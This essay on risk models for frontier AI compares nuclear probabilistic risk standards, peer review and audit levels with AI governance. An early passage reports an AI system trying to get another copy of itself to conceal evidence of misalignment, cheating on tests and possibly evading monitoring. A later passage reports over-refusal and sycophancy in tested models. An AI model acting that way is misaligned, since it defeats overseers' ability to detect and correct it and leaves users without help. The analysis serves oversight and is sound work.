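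Suppose the developer in the ransomware example uses the time horizon to estimate how often attackers gain control of a network after breaking in. It might choose 25% for the lowest of the three values, 40% for the middle one and 60% for the highest. With the other steps unchanged, the overall chance of success would be 2%, 3.2% or 4.8%, and 1,000 attempts would produce 20, 32 or 48 successes. The estimated annual loss would range from $10 million to $24 million depending on the scoring rule, which the final estimate would not show.

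METR adds that fewer visible problems in future systems could be a reason for more concern. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the system to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR worries that further training could teach systems to evade monitoring. If monitoring caught 20 of one system's 40 breaches but only 5 of its successor's 80, recorded breaches would fall from 20 to 5 while actual breaches doubled.

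### Checks on these inputs

For misuse, a reviewer can ask when the developer collected its data on misuse attempts and whether criminals already had a comparable AI system at the time. The developer should recalculate its total estimate on the assumption that attempts become more common when they succeed more often and less common when they succeed less often, and should give separate success rates for novices and experts. If the developer claims that its safeguards withstand a reference attacker, the reviewer needs to know that attacker's skills, time and budget, how many attacks were staged, and the result of each, including any attacks the developer considers unfair.

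For tests, the reviewer should ask for the result under each reasonable treatment of cheating, the number of attempts affected, and the definition of cheating that the developer chose before seeing the results. The reviewer also needs the wording of the tasks and the instructions given to the system, since METR notes that both can affect how often it cheats. The developer should separately report any runs in which the system showed signs of recognising the test. A large difference in behaviour between those runs and the rest would be a warning, but no difference would be weak reassurance, because the system may have recognised the test in other runs without showing it.

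Some of the most useful evidence is in a system's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI gave METR access to the raw chain of thought. The reviewer should also find out whether the developer has trained the system against its chain of thought, for example by penalising suspicious reasoning. Such training can lead a system to hide its intentions, and METR credited OpenAI for not doing it.

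The reviewer should also compare test results with records from ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test for the system to detect. To estimate how much those records miss, a developer could insert known examples of misbehaviour into its monitoring data and count how many its staff detect. If they found 30 out of 60, the reviewer would have grounds to estimate that there were twice as many incidents as were recorded, at least for misbehaviour of the kinds inserted. METR says that outsiders cannot use a traditional pre-release evaluation to establish whether AI systems are merely getting better at evading monitoring, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

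## Writing a common standard with graded requirements

The previous two sections suggested many things a reviewer could ask a developer for. If each reviewer used a different list, the same risk model could pass one review and fail another. An outsider could not tell whether the reviewers disagreed about the model or about what makes a model good. The nuclear industry avoids this with the joint standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). AI developers do not appear to have an equivalent yet.

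### How the nuclear standard works

The standard divides a PRA into technical elements, which are the main tasks in building one, such as finding initiating events, analysing failure data and estimating how often operators make mistakes. Each element has a few high-level requirements that state its aims in general terms. Each high-level requirement has more specific supporting requirements, which reviewers check one at a time.

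The labels follow this structure. For example, PT-D2 is a supporting requirement in ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2015), a companion standard on what happens after core damage. PT is the element covering the probabilities of the different ways an accident could develop, D is the fourth high-level requirement in that element, and 2 is the second supporting requirement under it.

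The requirements specify what an analyst has to achieve and mostly leave the choice of method to the analyst. For instance, an analyst has to account for failures that disable several pumps at once, but can choose among statistical models. Analysts can therefore adopt better methods without a new edition of the standard.

Many supporting requirements come in graded versions called capability categories. The 2009 edition, which the NRC endorses, has three. They differ in how detailed the modelling is, how much it uses plant-specific information, and how much departures from realism could affect the conclusions. The 2022 edition appears to drop the most demanding category, leaving two.

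The requirements for failure data, for example, become stricter with each category. For Category I, an analyst can mostly use industry-wide failure rates, adjusted for any unusual features of the plant. Category II requires realistic estimates for the failures that most affect the result, drawing on the plant's own records if there are enough of them. Category III extends this requirement to the rest of the equipment. The earlier pump estimate, which combined the plant's record with industry experience, follows the Category II approach.

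The grades apply to individual requirements, so one PRA can be in Category II for its failure data and Category I for its treatment of floods. Whether that is good enough depends on how the operator wants to use the model. An operator that wants to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer needs a detailed model of the plant's power supplies, but can probably accept a crude flood model if floods hardly affect the result. NRC staff have generally considered Category II adequate for most uses.

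A high category does not mean that a plant is safe, because an excellent PRA could show that the plant is dangerous.

### Endorsement with exceptions

NRC staff help write the standard, but the agency does not have to accept everything in it. ASME states that participation by federal employees is not government endorsement. The NRC separately compares the requirements with its own position on what a PRA needs, and it can adopt most of the standard while using written exceptions to reject or reinterpret particular passages.

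A regulator can also update parts of its endorsement without redoing the rest. In 2020 the NRC kept nearly all of its 2009 endorsement and changed only some definitions. In the same revision it endorsed, again with exceptions, an alternative set of earthquake requirements that ASME and ANS had issued in 2017, as well as a reactor owners' group's requirements for reviewing newly developed methods. An AI standard would probably need this flexibility even more, since its requirements on agents might need to change every year while those on documentation stayed the same.

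Endorsement also has legal consequences for plants with the newer combined licences. Before loading fuel, the operator must have a PRA that covers every type of initiating event and every operating mode for which an endorsed standard existed a year earlier. The same rule applies to the upgrade required every four years. The operator's legal duty therefore grows as the profession writes new standards and the NRC endorses them.

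Graded requirements could be useful for AI legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for such laws. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), these include mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced AI systems or use them internally. Without a standard, a developer could satisfy that duty with a one-word rating. A legislature could instead require a full risk model for each kind of harm that has an endorsed standard, and accept a looser assessment for other harms until they have one.

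### A sketch of an AI standard

The table below is an illustrative draft that no organisation has proposed. It has six supporting requirements, each at two grades, and Grade 2 includes everything in Grade 1. It uses "grade" instead of the nuclear term "capability category" because an AI developer would probably take that term to mean what its system can do.

| Requirement | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|
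| Scope | State the starting event, system boundary, end state and unit, and list what the model leaves out | Show with a pessimistic calculation that the omissions would not change the decision |
| Initiating events | Group the starting events, using past incidents and at least one outside taxonomy | Work back from the end state through the AI system's actual tools and connections, and justify every event left out |
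| Success probabilities | Estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded, and give the source | For the steps that matter most, use tests of the AI system as people actually run it, against realistic targets |
| Dependence | List the inputs and safeguards that could be wrong or fail for the same reason, and recalculate the total with them moving together | Estimate shared failures from tests or records and build them into the model |
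| Uncertainty | Give a range for every input and identify the one that matters most | Give a range for the total, with its median and average |
| Documentation | Record enough for another analyst to reproduce the total | Supply the underlying records, including each expert's answers and any results the developer discarded |

Each row would fall under a high-level requirement. The requirement for success probabilities, for example, might require the developer to base its estimates on evidence suited to the AI system, the attackers and the targets. None of the rows names a benchmark or a procedure for questioning experts. A requirement that named a particular benchmark would become useless once AI systems could solve all the benchmark's tasks.

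The grades describe the quality of the risk model, whereas proposed levels of audit assurance describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a developer's claims. An auditor could thoroughly check a Grade 1 model and confirm that it is Grade 1.

A real standard would need many more requirements. For instance, the draft has no requirement covering how attackers would respond to a safeguard or whether the AI system recognised its tests, although either could change an estimate more than anything in the documentation row. The draft also suits misuse better than misalignment, because a developer can test a system against realistic networks, but it is much less clear what test would show that a system with hidden aims will keep behaving well.

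### Grading the ransomware estimate

The example below shows how a reviewer might grade the hypothetical ransomware estimate of $10 million a year. It adds a few more hypothetical details about how the developer did the work.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Grade 1 | The developer uses the product scope and lists the omissions, but does not calculate how much they matter |
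| Initiating events | Grade 1 | It grouped the misuse attempts in its records and consulted a taxonomy, but did not work back from the losses |
| Success probabilities | Not met | It tested the 25% chance of gaining control on typical networks, not on networks that had already let an attacker in |
| Dependence | Grade 1 | It recalculated the total with all four errors moving together |
| Uncertainty | Grade 2 | It gives a range for the total, with the median and the average |
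| Documentation | Grade 1 | Another analyst can repeat the multiplication but cannot see the test records |

The estimate fails the third requirement even at Grade 1. The reviewer can see this by checking which networks the developer tested, without knowing the right value. If the true figure is 50%, as in the earlier example, the expected loss is $20 million a year.

How much the failed requirement matters depends on the decision. It does not affect the developer's comparison between a filter that would halve the number of break-ins and a monitor that would halve the attackers' chance of gaining control afterwards. Either would halve the total loss, whether the right figure is 25% or 50%. But if the monitor costs $7 million a year, whether it is worth buying depends on which figure is right, because it would prevent $5 million of losses a year at 25% and $10 million at 50%.

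Suppose a regulator allows expected losses of up to $15 million. The original estimate is under this limit but the corrected one is over it, so the developer would have to fix the fault before relying on the result. An overall score would obscure this, because meeting five of six requirements sounds fairly good. The regulator should therefore specify which requirements matter for its decision and what grade each must reach, preferably before it sees the developer's answer.

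Even if the estimate met Grade 2 on every requirement, it could be wrong. There might be 2,000 actors rather than 200, because most criminals avoid detection and a well-documented search could miss them. The standard makes such an error easier to find later but doesn't prevent it.

### Who would write it

ASME and ANS procedures require a balance of interests on the committee and an opportunity for public comment. The joint committee that approved the 2015 companion standard had 30 members. Going by the employers on its roster, about ten came from consulting and engineering firms, six from reactor vendors and only three from companies that ran plants. The others included staff from national laboratories, the NRC and the Department of Energy.

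This is balanced in that operators could not outvote everyone else. But many of the consultants and vendors presumably depended on operators for business, and no environmental or consumer group appears on the list. The NRC's separate endorsement offers some protection if the committee asks too little of the industry.

AI developers have started to organise something similar, although with a much narrower membership. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

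Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

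Much of what is public about SAFA comes from unnamed people through that one report. The most detailed summary is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. It describes four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of AI systems before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made
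- accrediting independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had enough resources.

None of SAFA's four functions sets a standard for risk models. Common rules for reporting incidents would help, because they could define what counts as an attempt or a breach and give analysts better data on initiating events. Accredited auditors would also need a standard to audit against. But SAFA could perform all four functions well and still leave each developer to calculate risk in its own way, or not at all.

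The companies modeled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms. Brokers generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. SAFA would have no such overseer under the current plan. Stan adds that SAFA's enforcement powers remain unspecified. In that respect it would be weaker than FINRA or the nuclear arrangement, in which the NRC can refuse an application that relies on a poor PRA.

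SAFA does not seem to have started work yet. The only claim of a launch comes from a news aggregator, and the three companies do not appear to have confirmed it.

### Meta's objection

Meta has opposed industry-wide standards. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls to coordinate on them, and the company thinks each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

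A company has good reasons to avoid accidents that hurt its customers. Its incentives are weaker when most of the harm falls on other people, as in the ransomware example, where the victims may never have dealt with the developer. Even a company with perfect incentives would have trouble proving to outsiders that its estimate was sound. A standard for risk models would only let others compare Meta's estimates with those of its competitors. It would not tell Meta how fast to work or what to release.

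A better argument for Meta's position is that its rivals would write the rules. 李 reports that SAFA would set the criteria for which systems need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round but could come under the standard later. Some people in the industry worry that this could become a barrier to entry. For example, a company that runs its system as a service could meet a requirement to monitor every user, but one that publishes its model's weights could not. The draft table avoids this particular problem because it requires an estimate of misuse but allows any method of obtaining it, though Grade 2 would be hard to reach without usage records.

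Competition law is another obstacle. Fladgate reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. An agreement on how to document a risk estimate seems less exposed to this accusation than an agreement on how fast to develop AI, particularly if the committee is open and its drafts are public.

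Meta has nevertheless accepted some cooperation. In September it and five other companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which matches Meta's view. But the Center for AI Safety points out that under the accord the companies also "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The signatories have since committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If each of the six writes its own, a reviewer will have to learn six standards and will have no common way to compare the results.

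A committee for risk models could include all six companies and still give them a minority of the seats. The other seats could go to insurers, security firms, academic risk analysts, likely victims such as hospitals, and public-interest groups. Government staff could take part, as NRC staff do, while their agency keeps the right to reject what the committee produces. The difficulty is finding enough people who understand both risk models and frontier AI systems and who neither work for a developer nor hope to.

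### Whether a standard would be premature

A standard written before anyone knows how to do the work well could do harm. Developers would adopt whatever methods existed at the time, and reviewers would have little reason to reward better ones. Developers could also pass by producing good paperwork. For example, a company that records the source of every probability would meet the draft standard's requirement to do so, even if every source is a guess.

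The early history of nuclear PRA partly supports this objection. ASME published its first PRA standard in 2002, 27 years after WASH-1400. By then, analysts had built models for plants across the United States, so the committee was largely choosing among established practices. An AI committee would have much less experience to draw on, because only a few groups have published quantified risk models for AI, and SaferAI has not compared its results with incident data.

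However, ASME and ANS have published requirements before they were sure that anyone could meet them. Work began in 2005 on the companion standard for accidents after core damage, and a first draft followed in 2011. The societies issued the standard in January 2015 for trial use only, partly because it drew on other standards that were unfinished. They asked users whether any realistic technique for estimating human error could satisfy requirement PT-D2 at Category II. They also asked how many people a peer review team should have and how long it should spend at the plant.

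Trial use limits the damage that an immature standard can do. According to its cover, the document is not an American National Standard, and its distribution must stop after 36 months unless the committee extends the period. The committee expects to revise the text after the trial, and the public must be able to review it before the societies submit it for approval as a national standard. Users can also ask the committee to interpret a single requirement, if they phrase the inquiry as a yes-or-no question. An AI developer might ask whether a batch of 20,000 agent runs may count as one attempt.

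Three years would be too long for AI. If each developer publishes a risk report every three to six months, as Anthropic expects to, a 12-month trial with three developers would produce 6 to 12 reports, enough to show which requirements reviewers interpret differently. The committee would also have to avoid extending the trial, because a provisional standard that stays in use for years can become established practice without anyone having decided that it is good enough. The societies originally gave the companion standard 24 months, and the NRC's guide for reactors with other coolants is also still on trial after its original period ran out.

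The objection about timing also applies to some parts of the draft more than others. Analysts already know how to state a scope, give a range and keep records, and developers could start doing these things immediately. Methods for estimating how likely adaptive attackers are to succeed, or how likely safeguards against a misaligned system are to fail together, are much less settled. A first edition could make the scope, uncertainty and documentation requirements firm and issue the others for trial use. If nobody has a credible method for reaching Grade 2 for a requirement, the committee should leave that grade blank so that no developer can claim to have reached it.

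The concern about paperwork is harder to answer. ASME does not approve, certify or rate anything, so a document from the committee would not show that a particular risk model is good. But a developer could still advertise that it "follows the standard" after meeting only the easy requirements at Grade 1. Publishing the result for every requirement, including those not met, would make such claims easier to challenge.

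The standard should also require predictions that can turn out to be wrong. If investigators find 60 successful ransomware attacks in a year instead of the predicted 20, the developer should have to explain the difference, however good its records are. For catastrophes, which nobody can count this way, the committee could give two teams the same AI system and the same evidence and ask each to build a risk model that meets every requirement. If one team estimated a catastrophe once in 1,000 years and the other once in 100,000, the requirements would be too loose for a regulator to rely on either figure.

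## Peer review by other AI developers

A standard does little good until someone competent checks a risk model against it. In the US nuclear industry, people who build the same kind of model for other operators do most of this checking. NRC staff told a committee examining their draft of the current Regulatory Guide 1.200 that the Commission had approved peer review in place of staff review about two decades earlier. AI developers employ many of the people best able to judge a competitor's risk model, but they have more reasons than nuclear operators to deny each other access.

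### How a nuclear peer review works

The Nuclear Energy Institute describes the procedure in NEI 17-07, a guidance document that the NRC endorses. The NRC has released a December 2018 draft with its staff's comments in the margins. The final version may differ in places, but the comments show where experienced regulators thought the procedure was weak.

The operator begins by grading its own PRA against each supporting requirement and noting where the evidence is. This gives it a chance to fix known faults and saves the reviewers from searching its files. One NRC commenter liked the idea but said that the few self-assessments so far had given only the grade the operator assigned itself.

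A full review needs at least five people, from operators, reactor vendors and contractors. The leader should have ten years' experience of nuclear PRA. Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, reviewers should have done the kind of work they are reviewing. NRC staff think it best to bar them from reviewing any part of the model that they or their direct supervisor worked on. Otherwise the independence rules are loose. The operator approves the team, which can include contractors who are doing other work for the operator. The institute argues that complete independence is hard to combine with enough expertise. According to another NRC comment, in the few cases where a reviewer's qualifications were questioned, the reviewer's CV was updated afterwards.

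Each reviewer reads for about a week, and the team then spends a week at the plant. The reviewers question the PRA staff and walk around the plant to check that the model matches the equipment. They can also ask the operator to rerun the model with different assumptions. Someone from the operator may sit with the team, except when the team is agreeing on grades.

Two or three reviewers propose grades for each part of the model, and the whole team decides them. A PRA fails a requirement for a systematic failure, not for an isolated mistake. If an analyst modelled the power supply correctly for 19 safety systems but forgot one, the PRA would probably meet the requirement, and the reviewers would record the omission separately. Such a defect can matter much more than the grade, since a similar omission made an elevenfold difference in the invented plant at the start.

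Reviewers who disagree with the team can record a dissent, but it does not count as a finding. The draft calls dissent "a highly undesirable situation" from the operator's perspective. NRC staff objected that a failure to agree should itself lead to some type of finding. They also objected to passages that seemed to let reviewers skip supporting requirements. NEI's later guidance for other reactor types, *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020), is clearer on the second point and has reviewers address every requirement within the review's scope.

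The team lists suggestions and examples of good practice separately from its findings. The draft also has a category for methods that the reviewers don't feel able to judge. An NRC commenter had never seen a team use this category, and remarked that experts find it difficult to admit they can't judge a method. The operator comments on a draft of the report and generally owns the final version.

An operator can close a finding by having qualified people independently check that it has fixed the problem. NRC staff may observe or audit these checks, and in July 2019 they met the institute to discuss what they had seen. An operator may use a PRA with open findings, but it has to work out whether they affect the application and justify its answer.

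The rules are stricter for newly developed methods. Reviewers have to examine the supporting evidence in detail, and the operator can't use the method in a licensing application while even one finding is open, unless the NRC accepts it. Nearly every method in an AI risk model would be new, so the first AI reviews would probably take longer than an ordinary nuclear one.

### Why rival operators cooperate

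Many nuclear operators sell electricity in separate regional markets, so a Georgia operator loses no customers when one of its engineers improves the PRA of a plant in Arizona.

Operators also suffer from each other's accidents. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) recounts how the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon it. In an essay on insurance and AI, aashishreddy explains that the Price-Anderson Act also requires US operators to buy as much private insurance as they can get and to pay retrospective premiums after a major accident at anyone's plant. aashishreddy argues that this gave operators a strong reason to monitor each other.

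Fear of the public reaction to an accident could give companies a stronger motive for peer review than the premiums do, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose an accident costs $10 billion, which the owners of 100 reactors share equally, so a company with two reactors pays $200 million. If peer review cuts the yearly chance of an accident at another company's plant from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, it saves this company an average of $200,000 a year, which may not cover the time of the reviewers it lends out. If the public reaction would also cost the company $2 billion through forced closures and new regulation, the saving is $2.2 million a year.

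Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident, and every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. INPO visits plants, monitors their operating data and spreads good practice. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Membership is voluntary, but insurers consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

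INPO's visits are different from PRA peer reviews, which reactor owners' groups and contractors organise. INPO examines how well people run a plant, and a well-run plant can still have a PRA that omits a shared power supply. INPO's international partner, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, also reviews operations. It uses its own performance objectives and criteria (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018) and mainly aims to help plants find weaknesses and make their own improvements (Rollenhagen, 2003). Camacho cites MIT research from 1998 that credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns. This is evidence that companies can usefully criticise each other's operations, but not that they are good at checking each other's estimates of accident frequency.

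In reviewing the July attack on Hugging Face, an AI counterpart of INPO would ask why OpenAI's responders let the cyber evaluation continue after they traced an alert to it in June. Reviewers of a risk model would instead ask what probability OpenAI had assigned to that kind of failure and on what evidence.

New companies may not feel the same pressure to join. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit fully, because INPO's model might need adapting for small reactors and the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee them. If new nuclear companies hold back even after Three Mile Island, a new AI developer could easily decide that it has more urgent things to do.

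### Competition, secrecy and shared blind spots

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use AI companies' expertise and resources, and they make recommendations for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. The companies clearly have the expertise, but they may not have the motives that keep nuclear operators cooperating.

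The leading developers sell similar products to the same customers, often worldwide. A reviewer could help their own employer by being unreasonably harsh or by passing on what they learned about a competitor. Developers share some risk, since a catastrophe involving one company's AI system could lead to restrictions on all of them. But a smaller accident might send that company's customers to its rivals, and AI developers have no equivalent of the retrospective premium. Creating one would be difficult because, as aashishreddy points out, insurers have no base rate for catastrophic AI incidents and courts may struggle to trace harm through several steps to one company's system.

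Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than in the nuclear industry, where vendors supply similar reactors to many operators. An AI developer's risk model may include test results for unreleased systems, which would interest competitors, and a list of requests that its filters fail to catch, which would interest criminals. Still, reviewers need less information than a developer might fear. To check the 25% chance of gaining control in the ransomware estimate, they need to know which networks the developer tested and how many trials it ran, but not how it trained the system.

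Competition law also restricts how developers can review each other's risk models. If rivals learned each other's release dates, or could delay a launch by refusing to finish a review, the arrangement might look like an agreement to slow down. Reviewers should therefore judge only the risk model and leave the release decision to the developer or a regulator. Even then, the companies would probably want legal clearance before starting.

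The small number of developers would also make reviewers less independent. In an industry of five companies, reviewers who criticise a company know that it will soon review their own. The five are also likely to share assumptions, since they use many of the same tests and hire each other's staff. If six reviewers each have an even chance of noticing any given defect, and their misses are unrelated, the team will miss about 1.6% of defects. But if one defect in five comes from an assumption that all six share, and so none of them notices it, the team will miss about 21%. Adding reviewers with the same background will hardly help.

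### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available AI systems, which may be the closest AI developers have come to peer review. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could complete the tests, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic's tests included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

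Both companies reported faults in their own products as well as their rival's. OpenAI found that the Claude systems were good at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's, but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often and made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own systems did, while o3 did well. It also found that nearly all the systems, including its own, sometimes agreed with users too readily.

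The exercise showed that direct competitors can give each other useful access and publish unflattering results. It also exposed each company's systems to tests that the company had not designed, which can reveal blind spots. But the systems were already public, and sharing access to them is much less sensitive than sharing an unreleased system or a record of security failures. The companies do not appear to have published a second round.

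Both companies tested how AI systems behave, but neither reviewed a risk model. They had no common standard for estimating how often harm would follow, and neither had to resolve the other's criticisms. For the ransomware estimate, a similar exchange might show that the developer's system helps with more criminal requests than the developer thought. It would not show that the developer had used the wrong kind of network to measure the chance of gaining control, or that the $10 million included attacks that would have happened anyway.

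### A workable procedure

The procedure suggested here adapts the nuclear one. An independent secretariat, perhaps at the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would choose the reviewers. The developer could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest but, unlike a nuclear operator, could not approve or reject the team.

A team of six might include three people from at least two other developers, two specialists in the kind of harm under review, and a risk analyst from another industry as leader. The reviewers from other developers should come from safety or security teams and should not work on competing products for an agreed period after the review. Nobody should review a company they recently worked for or hold shares in. The specialists and the leader are there partly to question what people from AI developers take for granted.

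The developer would first grade itself against the standard and supply evidence for every grade. The team would read for a week and then work for a week at the developer's offices, on its computers. Each team member's access would depend on their employer.

| Material | Reviewers from other developers | Specialists and team leader |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, calculations and ranges | Yes | Yes |
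| Test records and experts' answers | Yes, without details of unreleased features | Yes |
| Records of incidents and safeguard failures | Summaries with dates and counts | Yes |
| Working methods for defeating safeguards | No | Only those who need them |
| Model weights, training methods, prices and release dates | No | No |

If only the specialists see the full incident records, the three people who know most about running an AI system may not notice if the summaries leave something out. The leader should be able to ask the secretariat for wider access and should report any refusal.

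The reviewers would check every supporting requirement and have the developer recalculate its estimate with different inputs. If there is no regulator to set the required grades, the secretariat, not the developer, should set them. The 2018 nuclear draft lets the operator request a review against the lowest category. The team then need not record a finding for a requirement that is met only at that category. NRC staff complained that this practice had forced them to ask operators for the missing information later.

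Peer reviews of AI developers' risk estimates should be more public than those in the nuclear industry. Regulatory Guide 1.200 already endorses making reviews of newly developed methods public, and most AI methods would be new. The secretariat could publish the reviewers' names and employers, the scope, the grade for every requirement, any dissents, and a summary of each finding with its status. It could withhold details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and say that it had done so.

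Developers will dispute some findings. Suppose the reviewers of the ransomware estimate find that the 25% chance of gaining control should be nearer 50%. A developer that disagreed would have two weeks to reply in writing, after which the team would confirm, change or withdraw the finding. If the two sides still disagreed, a panel of three people with no ties to either would decide within a month. The panel might conclude that nobody knows the right value and ask for trials on networks that attackers have already entered. Until then, the finding would stay open and the developer would have to report both $10 million (at 25%) and $20 million (at 50%), so it would gain little by prolonging the dispute.

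### The workload

For example, 5 developers with 4 major releases each per year would need 20 reviews a year. If each review took 6 people 2 weeks, the total would be 240 person-weeks, or about a year's work for five full-time employees, which is very little for companies of this size. Checking that developers had fixed the problems found would add 40 person-weeks if two people spent a week on it after each review, and the developers' own preparation would add more.

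The number of qualified people is a more serious limit. The 20 reviews have 120 places to fill. With 30 qualified people, each would do four reviews, which would take eight weeks a year. With only 10, each would do 12 reviews over 24 weeks, which few employers would allow. The experienced reviewers would also have to train others. Under the nuclear draft, trainees can observe reviews without counting as team members, and an AI secretariat could allow this from the start.

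Reviewers could save time by examining each developer's whole risk model once a year and, for its other three releases, only the changes. If those shorter reviews took three people one week each, the annual total would fall to 105 person-weeks. The team could also start before the AI system is finished, as NEI allows for a reactor still in design, but it would then have to check the final test results before release.

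### Signs of failure

Reciprocal leniency would be hard to detect from a single review, because a developer with few findings may have either lenient reviewers or a good risk model. The secretariat could test reviewers on an anonymous practice risk model with ten planted errors. If they found eight of those but almost never recorded a finding against companies that were about to review their own employer, the secretariat would have reason to suspect leniency. It could then have people from outside the AI industry repeat a few of the reviews.

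Open findings are easier to count, but the total closed can be misleading. If 20 reviews a year produce 100 findings and developers close 60 of them each year, they will have closed 180 after three years and still have 120 open. The secretariat should so publish how long each finding has been open and whether it could change a decision. One NRC commenter on the 2018 draft, who evidently knew the system well, complained that operators did not even fix the problems reviewers had identified, though this is one person's impression.

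Shared assumptions are the hardest to notice, because everyone involved may be satisfied with the review. Two separate teams could examine the same risk model to estimate how many defects remain. Suppose the first team finds eight defects and the second finds six, with four in common. The second team found half of the first team's defects, so its six are probably about half of the total, which would be 12. Together the teams found ten, so about two remain. But if both teams have the same blind spots, they will tend to find the same defects and miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low. The second team should therefore come largely from outside the AI companies.

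In a field this new, it would also be suspicious if reviewers never dissented or never admitted that they could not judge a method. Large differences in how teams grade similar work would be suspicious too. The nuclear draft lists consistency between reviews as an aim, but an NRC commenter pointed out that nobody had a mechanism for collecting and reporting inconsistencies. According to another comment, if reviewers were still striving for consistency after almost 20 years, they were perhaps "doing something fundamentally wrong". Starting with the first review, an AI secretariat could record every grade and the reason for it, to see when two teams had read the same requirement differently.

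## Independent auditors and embedded evaluators

AI policy has mostly favoured outside auditors over review by rival companies. An outside auditor sells no competing product and does not expect the developer to review the auditor's work in return. But it may know less about building AI systems, and it usually depends on the developer for access and payment. Recent laws and pledges also give auditors a different job from nuclear peer reviewers. Under most of them, auditors check whether a company's controls work or whether it kept its promises, which they can do without judging whether its risk estimate is sound.

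### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It calls for third parties to use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. They would examine internal use as well as products, so they would cover an attack that began in an internal test, like the one on Hugging Face in July. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could perform such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

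The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the AI system, with filters on or off, and selected documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
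| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, samples of test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuing access to internal safety communications and authority to examine anything | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
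| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if someone invests heavily in the methods.

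A higher level means that the auditor takes less on trust, whereas the nuclear capability categories and the draft AI standard's grades rate the risk model itself. Suppose the developer says that its 25% ransomware estimate comes from gaining control of the network in 50 of 200 trials. An AAL-1 auditor would largely have to believe this. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat a sample of the trials, and at AAL-3 it could search for trials that the developer left out. An AAL-4 auditor could be confident that nobody had invented the records.

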